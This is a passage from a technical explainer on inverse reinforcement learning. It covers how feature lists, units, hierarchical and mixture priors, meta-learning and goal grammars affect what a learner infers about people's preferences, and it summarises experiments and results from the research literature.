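In the last row, the robot steers hot coffee towards the person. If the learner started again with demonstrations from this arrangement, it would get a weight of −0.8 and conclude that the person likes having coffee near the laptop. The change of sign would at least be a clue that a feature is missing.

### When there are too many features

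Adding the body's distance to the list solves this problem, and if the person turns out not to care about their body, the learner can set that weight to zero. Unlike a missing feature, an extra one therefore doesn't prevent the learner from representing the person's true goal.

Using more features requires more data. In the least-squares version, if two features have a correlation of 0.8, separating them takes $1/(1-0.8^2)$, or about 2.8, times as many paths to estimate the laptop's weight equally precisely. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the number of demonstrations sufficient to guarantee a good policy grows in proportion to $k\log(2k/\delta)$, where $k$ is the number of features and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from 8 features to 64 multiplies that number by about 11. In their test on a grid divided into 64 regions, only a few of which had any reward,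 the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified which regions those were. Ziebart and colleagues give a more optimistic bound, in which the error in the estimated totals depends on the number of features only through its logarithm.

Longer lists of features can express more rewards. At the extreme, as Abbeel and Ng point out, a separate feature for every state and action can express any reward. But the learner then faces the original ambiguity about which reward explains the behaviour, and what it learns about one state doesn't help it infer the reward in any other.

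Long lists can also do harm well before that point. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of paths instead of from demonstrations. The researchers generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so the data contained no human errors. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 comparisons, then trained a simulated robot to maximise that learned reward.

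| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward doesn't depend on the arm's angular velocity, but the two were slightly correlated in the training data, so the learned reward gave velocity a small spurious weight. Spinning took velocity far outside its usual range, where even a small weight produces a lot of reward. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed.

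Removing irrelevant features didn't help with feeding, because the network had misused a relevant one. In most of the training paths, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back was nearly the same as moving it closer to the mouth. The network learned "further back", and the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind their head.

More data only partly solved the problem. Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching. But for a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 comparisons or more.

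Tien and colleagues also tested a missing feature in a separate comparison on the feeding task. Hiding information about the food from the learner cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden. The robot could therefore feed someone without this information, but the learner needed it to work out that the goal was to deliver the food.

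The scratching task shows that giving the learner all the relevant information may not be enough. The network had all the positions and forces that define a scratch, but it failed to combine them, even when it was larger and had more data. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added one feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

Recent work tries to supply the missing causal information. If the box a person prefers has always been large and red, a learner may later choose a small red box over a large blue one, even if the person cares only about size. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that asking people for the reason behind each choice significantly reduces such mistakes. In reward models for chatbots, the length and style of a response can mislead the learner in the same way. The method in *Factored Causal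 Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) is designed to separate such factors from those that determine the reward.

### Units matter too

Even a complete list of features can mislead if the units are wrong. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, show this for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with a small counterexample. In a coffee version of it, the features are the number of cups delivered and the litres spilled. The expert and the learned policy each deliver one cup, but the expert spills nothing and the learned policy spills 10 millilitres, so their feature totals differ by only 0.01.

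If the person minds a spilled litre as much as they value a delivered cup, the learned policy is worth 0.99 to them and the expert's is worth 1. If they mind a spilled millilitre that much, the learned policy is worth −9. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which assumes weights no larger than 1, because this person's weight on litres is 1,000. The designer's choice of units therefore amounts to an assumption about how much the person could care. The same is true under a Gaussian or Laplace prior over weights, which would treat a weight of 1,000 per litre as far less likely than the equivalent weight of 1 per millilitre.

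Neu and Szepesvári's alternative adjusts the weights until the resulting policy picks the same actions as the expert. Their "natural gradient" version measures each adjustment by how much it changes the policy instead of the weights, so the features' units matter little.

One experiment compared the methods on a 10-by-10 grid with five features, measuring the squared difference between the learned and expert action probabilities. Replacing the features with random combinations that could still express the true reward raised the error of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm from 0.047 to 0.070, while adding noise to the features instead raised it to 0.247. The error for natural gradients was 0.005 with the original features, 0 with the random combinations and 0.016 with the noisy features.

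The first increase is weak evidence, since Abbeel and Ng's algorithm had a standard deviation of 0.148 even with the original features. The comparison also favours natural gradients, which directly minimise this kind of error, while Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's total reward. Still, the gap was large with noisy features, which are the realistic case.

### Letting the learner choose

A designer who isn't sure which features matter can supply many and let the learner drop some. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, do this with a prior over functions. A Gaussian process treats the rewards of any set of states as jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that a formula called the kernel computes from their features:

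$$k(x,x') = v\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_m \lambda_m\,(x_m-x'_m)^2\Big)$$

Here $x_m$ and $x'_m$ are the values of feature $m$ in two states, $v$ is the overall variance, and $\lambda_m$ is the relevance of feature $m$. The learner infers which rewards should vary together by fitting the $\lambda_m$, whereas in the soccer game the designers specified this by hand.

Suppose two spots on the table differ by 2 units in their distance from the laptop and are otherwise the same. If the laptop's relevance is 1, their rewards have a correlation of $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, so they can easily differ. If its relevance is 0, the correlation is 1 and the two spots must have the same reward.

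The learner looks for the rewards and relevances that best balance how well they explain the demonstrations, how probable the rewards are under the kernel, and a penalty of $\sum_m\log(\lambda_m+1)$ for using many features. Scoring rewards by their probability under the kernel also favours simple kernels, in which rewards move together. A feature therefore keeps a high relevance only if the person's behaviour is hard to explain without it.

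Levine and colleagues tested this on a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects. Being within 3 squares of the first colour was bad, unless the second colour was within 2 squares, in which case it was good. No weighted sum of the distances can express this rule. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the learned reward led to behaviour as good as the true reward did, including on new maps. Their method continued to perform well as they added irrelevant colours, and it beat maximum-entropy IRL, which was limited to weighted sums. In a highway simulation with human demonstrations, their method learned to penalise speeding near police cars, which the earlier methods did not capture accurately.

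The grid results come from favourable conditions, because the simulated expert made exactly the kind of mistakes that the learner's human model assumed. The kernel also brings an assumption of its own, that similar feature values usually mean similar rewards. (Levine and colleagues offer a second kernel for rewards that change abruptly.)

Later methods also construct the features. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, stack several Gaussian processes so that the learner can form more abstract features from those it receives. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate powers and products of the state variables and keep those that correlate with the probability of the demonstrated paths. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*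 (2024) describes how to choose a small set of features using only the states the expert visited. All of these methods still depend on what the state includes. If the state records the positions of the cup and the laptop but not of the person, no formula will produce the distance from the person's body.

### Eight features for a language model

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead deliberately kept the list of features short. Their method, PARED, learns a reward for a language model's responses from eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores assigned by another language model, five numbers describing the mix of topics, and the length.

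PARED trains a simple classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own responses, using 44 terms: the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the response is a demonstration. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to increase this reward without drifting too far from its starting point, and PARED keeps refitting the classifier as the responses change. Wiliński and colleagues show that the classifier can do no better than guessing if and only if the averages of all 44 terms are the same for the demonstrations and the responses. PARED is therefore an extended version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

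Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 rather than people wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half of them for adults and half for children. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the trained models' responses against those of the original models. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the alternatives, trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

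| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Imitation, then maximising the average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

PARED, which learns from demonstrations how to combine eight features, improved on imitation alone for both models. With Gemma, however, it did much worse than simply maximising the average of two of those features.

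It is also unclear why PARED helped. Wiliński and colleagues measured how far the models' features were from those of the demonstrations. When training started from a model that had already imitated the demonstrations, this distance rose, from 0.0075 to 0.0236 for Qwen, even though the judge preferred the resulting responses, so closer overall matching of the features cannot explain the improvement.

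A short list of features makes mistakes easier to find. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting the classifier, Qwen's responses grew from an average of 574 tokens (word fragments) to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The win rate was 58.1%, well below imitation alone. The cause was a large positive weight on length, visible in the classifier's coefficients. Refitting kept the average at about 650 tokens. Removing length from the list also worked. The win rate was then 83.7% without refitting and 84.6% with it, although these figures come from a separate round of judging.

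This restriction means that PARED can learn from the demonstrations only what its eight numbers capture. For example, if the demonstrations included careful statements of uncertainty, and these didn't affect the helpfulness or harmlessness scores, an overconfident response with the same eight numbers would earn the same reward.

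## What can a prior borrow from other people and other tasks?

A learner that has watched many people carry coffee past laptops can use their behaviour to guess what the next person wants. It then needs far fewer demonstrations from a typical person, but its estimates for an unusual person can get worse.

### Estimating the population

The designer of an ordinary prior has to choose its mean and spread. A hierarchical prior infers them from a group of people instead. It has two levels:

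$$\theta \sim P(\theta), \qquad R_m \sim P(R\mid\theta)\ \text{ for each person } m$$

The parameters $\theta$ describe the population, for example the average weight people give to laptop distance and how much that weight varies. Each person's reward function $R_m$ is a draw from this population. The designer chooses only $P(\theta)$, the hyperprior. If $M$ people provide demonstrations $D_1,\dots,D_M$, the joint posterior is

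$$P(\theta, R_1,\dots,R_M \mid D_1,\dots,D_M) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(R_m\mid\theta)\,P(D_m\mid R_m)$$

Because $\theta$ is unknown, each demonstration shifts the learner's estimate of it, which changes the prior for everyone. If $\theta$ were known, one person's demonstrations would carry no information about anyone else.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) applied this model to IRL in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. In their version, $m$ can stand for different people doing the same task or for different tasks. They also infer a separate $\beta$ for each demonstrator. To keep the reward's scale from being confused with $\beta$, they use a Dirichlet prior, which makes the states' rewards non-negative and sum to 1.

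Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their hierarchical learner on randomly generated tasks, with one 50-step demonstration of each. With 20 tasks, its policies lost less value than those of a flat model, which assumes that every demonstration has the same reward function. The hierarchical learner's advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the flat model slowly got worse. The test favoured the hierarchical learner, because the researchers generated the rewards from the kind of hierarchical model that it assumed.

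### The cost of being unusual

Suppose the learner has already worked out the population and wants to estimate one person's weight on the distance between cup and laptop. The population mean is +1, since most people keep coffee away from laptops, and the variance between people is 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, each demonstration gives a direct but noisy reading of the person's weight, with a noise variance of 1. After $n$ demonstrations with an average reading of $\bar y$, the posterior mean is

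$$\hat w = \frac{n\,\bar y + 4\times 1}{n+4}$$

The 4 is the noise variance divided by the population variance, so the population counts for as much as four demonstrations.

Someone who likes their coffee within reach while typing might give demonstrations that average −1. The estimate is +0.33 after two demonstrations, so a robot using it would still move the cup away from the laptop. The estimate falls to zero after four demonstrations and to −0.43 after ten. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this pull towards the population mean.

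The table compares the expected squared error with and without the population prior, for a person at the population mean and for a person whose true weight is −1.

| Demonstrations | Estimate if they average −1 | Error without the prior | Error with it, true weight +1 | Error with it, true weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.33 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| 10 | −0.43 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

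With two demonstrations, the prior reduces the error for anyone whose true weight is within 1 of the mean, which is about 95% of this population. The average error falls from 0.50 to 0.17, but the error for the person whose true weight is −1 nearly quadruples.

If the population is Gaussian, only about one person in 30,000 has a weight of −1 or lower, and the learner is right to treat two such demonstrations as mostly noise. This becomes a mistake when such people are more common than the Gaussian predicts. A learner that has mostly watched people who resemble one another will also underestimate the variance. If it infers 0.05 instead of 0.25, the population carries as much weight as 20 demonstrations, and the same person has to provide 20 before the estimate reaches zero.

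*Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) builds shrinkage into a faster algorithm. When fitting the weights $w_i$ for task $i$, the algorithm adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_i - \bar w\rVert^2$, where $\bar w$ is the current average across tasks. This amounts to assuming that the task weights come from a Gaussian population with mean $\bar w$ and variance $1/\lambda$.

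The test was a nine-by-nine grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One demonstrator liked silver and was neutral about gold, a second had the opposite tastes, and a third liked both. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two demonstrators and between 1 and 100 from the remaining one. Two demonstrations from the remaining demonstrator were enough for near-optimal behaviour in all five runs. Without borrowing from the other two, the learner needed at least 50 even in its best run. Treating all the demonstrations as one person's worked well for the demonstrator who liked both metals, but never earned a positive total reward for either of the others.

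The strength of the prior mattered when demonstrations were scarce. Of the three strengths Gleave and Habryka compared, $\lambda = 0.1$ worked best. At $\lambda = 1$, results varied widely between runs, probably because the prior was strong enough to make the learner too sensitive to the other demonstrators' behaviour. By 20 demonstrations, all three strengths gave near-optimal behaviour. However, the three demonstrators agreed about dirt, grass and lava, so the experiment didn't include anyone with very unusual preferences.

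### Several kinds of people

A Gaussian population has a single centre, so if some people keep their coffee away from the laptop and others want it close, the average weight may match nobody's preference. A mixture prior instead divides the population into groups.

Suppose 95% of people have weights around +1 and 5% have weights around −1, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. The estimate for the person whose demonstrations average −1 is now −0.24 after two demonstrations, −0.74 after four and −0.97 after ten. The learner can explain the demonstrations by placing the person in the smaller group, but only if the prior includes that group.

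Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), let the learner infer how many groups there are. They use a Dirichlet process, which puts no limit on the number. All the demonstrations in a group share one reward function. If the learner has already sorted $M$ demonstrations, with $n_k$ of them in group $k$, the prior probabilities for the next one are

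$$P(\text{group } k) = \frac{n_k}{M+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new group}) = \frac{\alpha}{M+\alpha}$$

A new group gets a reward function from a base distribution, such as a broad Gaussian. The concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how readily new groups form.

With $\alpha = 1$ and nine earlier demonstrations, six from people protecting the laptop and three from people protecting their body, the next demonstration has a prior probability of 0.6 of belonging to the laptop group, 0.3 of belonging to the body group and 0.1 of starting a new group. A goal that nobody has shown before therefore starts with a small probability instead of zero. If the demonstration's path has probability 0.01 under each existing goal and an average probability of 0.2 over goals drawn from the base distribution, multiplying the priors by these likelihoods gives 0.006, 0.003 and 0.02. The new group then has a posterior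 probability of 69%.

Choi and Kim tested this on a simulated highway with three driving styles and three demonstrations of each. The method found 3.1 to 3.3 groups on average. Its rewards led to an average loss in value of about 0.35, compared with 0.52 when the learner treated each demonstration separately. An older clustering method lost 4.53 when limited to the correct number of groups, because it often got stuck in poor solutions. In a separate grid test, grouping helped little with few demonstrations per person, because the learner had too little data to group people correctly.

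They also tried it on a version of the video game Mario Bros., with three games from each of four players. The method sorted the twelve games into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's games with the expert's and split the enemy killer's games into two groups, but the learned rewards matched the playing styles well.

*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) later combined the mixture with maximum-entropy IRL, favouring a small number of groups. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm removed blemished onions from a conveyor belt, either by inspecting them one at a time or by rolling several over at once. Inspection removed 4 of 12 blemished onions and no good ones, while rolling removed 8 blemished onions but also 4 good ones.

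The robot removed 3 blemished onions by inspection and 6 by rolling when it used the rewards learned by the new method, compared with 2 and 5 for Choi and Kim's method. An improvement of one onion per technique is weak evidence that the robot sorts better with the new method. In a few runs, the new method found only one group instead of two.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the Dirichlet-process approach. Katupilla and Lakshminath reimplemented the approach on a grid of coloured objects and scored how well it grouped the demonstrations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 1 with two kinds of expert and 20 demonstrations, but only 0.48 to 0.58 with three kinds. On one grid, the learner found the right number of groups but put many demonstrations in the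 wrong ones. That grid had no blue objects, so experts who liked blue and disliked red could only avoid red, and they behaved much like experts who liked black.

Even perfect grouping did not guarantee accurate rewards. In the two-expert test, the average distance between the true and recovered weights was 1.355, after scaling both to length 1. Two unrelated sets of weights would be 1.41 apart.

The inferred number of groups also depends on $\alpha$ and on how long the algorithm runs. With $\alpha = 5$ and 20 demonstrations, the expected number of groups under the prior alone is eight or nine. In shorter runs, Katupilla and Lakshminath found three groups with $\alpha$ between 1 and 5 and four with $\alpha$ of 7 or 10, although there were really two. They found the correct two in a longer run with $\alpha = 5$, so at least part of the error came from stopping too early.

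### Learning a good starting point

Averaging weights makes less sense when the reward is a large neural network, because a small change in one parameter can matter far more than a large change in another. An alternative is meta-learning, which uses many earlier tasks to make learning a new one faster. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) presents a version called MandRIL, which looks for starting parameters $\theta$ from which a few small adjustments produce a good reward function for a new task.

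For each training task, MandRIL splits the demonstrations in two. It uses the first part to adjust the parameters by a gradient step of size $a$:

$$\phi = \theta - a\,\nabla L_{\text{first}}(\theta)$$

Here $L$ measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations. MandRIL then checks how well the adjusted parameters $\phi$ explain the second part, and changes $\theta$ to improve that result across all the tasks. A starting point $\theta$ can therefore be good even if it explains the demonstrations poorly before adjustment.

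Starting gradient descent from a fixed point and stopping early has much the same effect as a Gaussian prior. In the coffee example, two demonstrations averaging −1 give a squared-error loss of $\frac{2}{2}(w+1)^2$, whose slope is 4 at the starting point of +1. One step with $a = 1/6$ gives +0.33, exactly the shrinkage estimate. Xu and colleagues note that the match is exact only for quadratic losses and is a coarse approximation for deep networks.

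MandRIL was trained on 1,004 tasks in simulated homes, where an agent had to go to an object or place, or pick something up and take it elsewhere. The table shows success rates on new tasks after five demonstrations.

| Starting point | Fetch, familiar homes | Go to, familiar homes | Fetch, new homes | Go to, new homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Best average reward on earlier tasks | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
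| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| MandRIL, before any adjustment | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

A network trained to do well on average across the earlier tasks did worse than one that started from random parameters. In a second environment, where the agent navigated between small images of objects, MandRIL had a clear advantage with few demonstrations, but learning from scratch caught up at about 20. MandRIL also did best with objects absent from its training.

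MandRIL needs a finite set of states and known dynamics. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) removes these limits by training two networks. One infers a description of the task from a single demonstration, and the other takes that description as an extra input when computing the reward.

Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalize and Guide* that both methods still need access to the training environments. A company may have recordings of robots cleaning many homes but be unable to recreate those homes. Liu and Zhang's method needs only the recordings and practice in the new environment. It averaged a success rate of 81.2% on navigation and manipulation tasks, 24.7 percentage points above the best alternative for each task.

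### People from outside the population

All these methods rely on the new person or task resembling the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and Yu and colleagues assume the same about their task descriptions. MandRIL's new homes tested this assumption only mildly, since the agent still had to find objects and carry them around. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) notes that starting points learned this way can be harmful for tasks outside the training distribution.

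*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption about what people share. Each person can have their own reward function, but everyone's choices must be combinations of the same few patterns. If the patterns are caution about laptops and caution about bodies, the learner can estimate how strongly a person follows each one by watching them in a few situations. It can then predict what they would do in situations where it has watched only other people.

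The test used 128 simulated agents and 500 decisions from each. The table shows the correlation between the true and inferred rewards in situations that an agent had never visited but other agents had.

| Method | Driving | Navigation | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patterns | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Four groups | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Each agent separately | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The method can borrow only what the other agents reveal. Tran and colleagues deleted demonstrations from the agents that provided the most information about one pattern in certain situations. The error in that pattern grew steadily, and by more than when they deleted the same number from other agents. The same problem would arise for a person who cares about something nobody else does, because other people's behaviour provides no evidence about it. The experiments didn't test this case, since all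 the simulated agents had preferences along the same four dimensions.

The problem also arises when language models learn the preferences of individual users. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) use a method similar to MandRIL to learn starting weights for several shared reward functions, then adjust the weights to fit each user's few choices between responses. They argue that ordinary meta-learning neglects users with unusual preferences because it minimises the average error, so their method gives more weight during training to users whose preferences it predicts badly. This should help with unusual users like those in the training data, but it can't give weight to kinds of users missing from that data.

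Measuring accuracy separately for each group is one way to check whether predictions are worse for minorities. *P-GenRM* (2026) does this for a model that predicts people's preferences between chatbot responses, in groups of 18 to 930 samples. Accuracy was 65.3% averaged over samples and 65.2% averaged over groups, so small groups did about as well as large ones. But these averages could still hide large errors for an unusual person within a group, like the coffee drinker who wants the cup next to the laptop.

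## Can a prior copy the way people represent goals?

Cognitive scientists have found that people often explain each other's behaviour with goals made of parts, such as "coffee, then the bus, unless it rains". A grammar can turn this idea into a prior, but there is little evidence so far on whether such a prior recovers people's goals better than a simpler one.

### Goals made of parts

Suppose someone wants to get coffee and then catch the bus. Reaching the bus stop is worth something to them only after they have had the coffee. If the state includes only the person's location, no single reward for being at the bus stop is right both before and after the coffee.

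*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) gives several more examples. A thirsty person values both soda and water, but after drinking one has little use for the other. Someone who takes milk in their coffee wants the two together and neither alone. "Breakfast" is a single desire that a person can satisfy by cooking at home or going to either of two cafés.

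A designer can handle the first case by adding a fact to the state, such as whether the person has had coffee yet, but only after working out which facts matter. A reward machine does this more systematically, using a small chart of stages. Events move the person from one stage to the next, and the reward depends on the stage. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers reward machines directly from an expert's behaviour, and its method compares favourably with an earlier one that could learn only all-or-nothing rewards.

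### A grammar as a prior

A probabilistic grammar is a set of rules for building goals, each with a probability. Here is a small one with invented numbers:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| The goal is to visit one place | 0.6 |
| The goal is "X and Y", two smaller goals in either order | 0.2 |
| The goal is "X then Y", two smaller goals in that order | 0.2 |

The places are a coffee shop, a bus stop and a bakery, each with probability 1/3. The prior probability of a goal is the product of the probabilities of all the choices that go into building it:

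$$P(\text{coffee}) = 0.6\times\tfrac13 = 0.2$$

$$P(\text{coffee then bus}) = 0.2\times 0.2\times 0.2 = 0.008$$

The shorter goal is 25 times as likely, and adding another "then" and another place multiplies the probability by 0.04 again. The grammar can produce infinitely many goals, but their probabilities sum to 1 because the building process always ends. It ends because each goal splits into 0.8 smaller goals on average.

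Observed behaviour can outweigh this preference for short goals. Suppose the person walks to the coffee shop and then to the bus stop, a path with probability 0.5 under "coffee then bus" and 0.05 under "coffee". Seeing this on one day cuts the odds in favour of "coffee" from 25:1 to 2.5:1, and seeing it on a second day reverses them to 4:1 in favour of "coffee then bus".

The grammar also gives an unwanted advantage to goals that can be phrased in more than one way. "Coffee and bus" and "bus and coffee" are the same goal, and each phrasing has a probability of 0.008, so the goal of visiting both in either order gets 0.016. That is twice the prior of "coffee then bus", only because the goal has two phrasings. The harm is small here. If both orders are equally convenient, a person who doesn't care about the order starts with coffee only half the time, so observing coffee first on one day makes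 the two goals equally likely. With longer goals, the number of equivalent phrasings grows quickly.

This grammar cannot express "unless it rains", so any goal with that condition has a prior probability of zero. Adding a rule for "unless" would solve this, but the designer has to anticipate the need for it.

### Do people see structure in each other's goals?

Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning Structured Preferences*, took three utility functions from economics. Each gives the value of having $A$ units of one good and $B$ units of another, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

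- Substitutes, $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)B$: two brands of cherry soda, either of which will do.
- Complements, $\min(\alpha A, (1-\alpha)B)$: bicycle frames and wheels, where a third wheel adds nothing unless there is a second frame.
- Cobb-Douglas, $A^{\alpha}B^{1-\alpha}$: days on the beach and days on a cruise, where a mixture is best but more of either still helps.

Only the first is a weighted sum, the form that most feature-based IRL assumes.

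They gave 480 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, short stories about somebody choosing between bundles. In one, John picks 3 days on the beach and 4 on a cruise over 4 on the beach and 2 on a cruise. The next year he can have 5 and 5 or 8 and 2, and the participant says which he should take. There were 11 stories, each with 16 sets of numbers. The table shows the average correlation between people's judgements and five models. The last two are rules of thumb that don't calculate utility: choosing the bundle with more of the preferred good, or choosing the one whose ratio of goods is closest to that of the bundle picked before.

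| Stories about | Substitutes | Complements | Cobb-Douglas | More of the preferred good | Same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Complements | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Cobb-Douglas goods | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Bergen and colleagues found that people clearly reasoned differently about complements than about other goods, but found no evidence that they distinguished Cobb-Douglas goods from substitutes. The rules of thumb did about as well as the utility functions, although the utility functions better captured how strongly people favoured one bundle. So people notice when two goods belong together, but may not use anything like an economist's formula. The experiment didn't test whether a learner could discover the structure, because the researchers specified the kind of goods in each story for the model.

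Velez-Ginorio and colleagues used a grammar that combines places with "and", "or" and "then", with a prior that penalises long expressions. To explain an action, the model lists every sequence of visits that would satisfy a desire and assumes that people tend to choose the one that takes the least effort. For example, the desire "Either coffee and milk, or just tea, and then a scone" gives three sequences.

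Thirty-three people saw 19 maps of somebody visiting up to three places, on one day or two, and rated three possible desires for each map from 0 to 10. The model's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.92. When the person on the map went to A and then C, participants rated "A then C" higher than "A and C", and the gap grew when the person did the same thing again. The explanation under the model is the same as in the coffee example: someone indifferent to the order would sometimes have started with C.

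An alternative model, which checked only whether the actions satisfied the desire, reached 0.80. Both models used the same grammar and prior, so the difference in their scores is evidence about the human model, not the grammar. Participants also rated only the three desires that the full model ranked most probable, so they could not suggest a goal that the grammar had missed.

### Goals that people invent

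Visiting places on a map is a narrow test. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to make up their own goals. Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and invented a single-player game with a scoring system. Of the 192 people contacted, 114 finished, and the final dataset has 98 games.

The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Each program must specify what to track (for instance, that the player throws a ball and it ends up in the bin) and how to turn this into points. It can also include rules for setting up the room and ending the game. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone playing and return a score, so the program is a reward function that depends on history.

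People often reused the same structures. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. The games also reflected physical common sense. People proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates games. It scores each program on 89 properties, with weights chosen to best separate the 98 real games from about 100,000 damaged versions, each made by replacing a random part of a real game. An evolutionary search then mutates and recombines programs, and keeps the highest-scoring one in each of 2,000 categories, such as games with one throwing element and two stacking elements.

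One hundred people rated games on seven five-point scales, including how fun and how human-like they were, without knowing where each game came from. They gave 892 sets of ratings. Generated games from the same categories as real ones did not differ significantly from the real games on any scale. Generated games from categories that no participant had used were harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. The raters agreed only weakly, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the real games and the generated games from the same categories.

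The most useful result for choosing a prior comes from the supplement, where the researchers fitted the grammar's rule probabilities to the real games and drew 6,144,000 programs from the grammar. Only 11 passed a basic coherence check that all 98 real games pass. The grammar can combine any parts that fit together grammatically, so it can produce a game that ends after five throws but gives points only for blocks on the desk, or one that requires a bin to be inside a ball. A simple grammar prior would therefore put nearly all its probability on goals that nobody has.

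The scoring model does much better because it includes some knowledge of what goes together. When the researchers removed the two properties that measure physical feasibility, the share of generated games whose elements had each been achieved by someone in the recordings fell from 76% to 29%. In principle, such a score could serve as a prior, with higher-scoring goals treated as more probable. Davidson and colleagues propose using goal programs as a prior for inferring people's goals but leave this to future work.

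It is also unclear how far the language extends beyond games. The instructions required a scoring system, which favours goals that a program can express, and the researchers left out two games as too complex to model. They note that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

### Inferring a game from how someone plays

A follow-up, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), did infer goals from behaviour. Participants launched a ball into a two-dimensional scene of bins, portals and conveyor belts, choosing only the angle and power of each shot. They invented goals, assigned points to different outcomes and recorded at least six attempts at each goal. The 107 people who submitted data produced 394 usable goals after exclusions.

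A language model translated these goals into programs, and the researchers checked and corrected the translations. The programs test whether something happens at any time in flight ("once"), when everything has settled ("at end"), or in a certain order ("then"). In one participant's goal, the ball earned 5 points for passing over the conveyor belts and 10 for landing in the top bin, and lost 5 for hitting the portal.

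The inference method is a simple form of IRL. For each candidate goal, it simulates all 36,000 combinations of angle and power and scores each one. It then averages the scores over neighbouring shots, so that a near miss gets some credit, and converts them into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. It selects the goal that gives the recorded attempts the highest probability.

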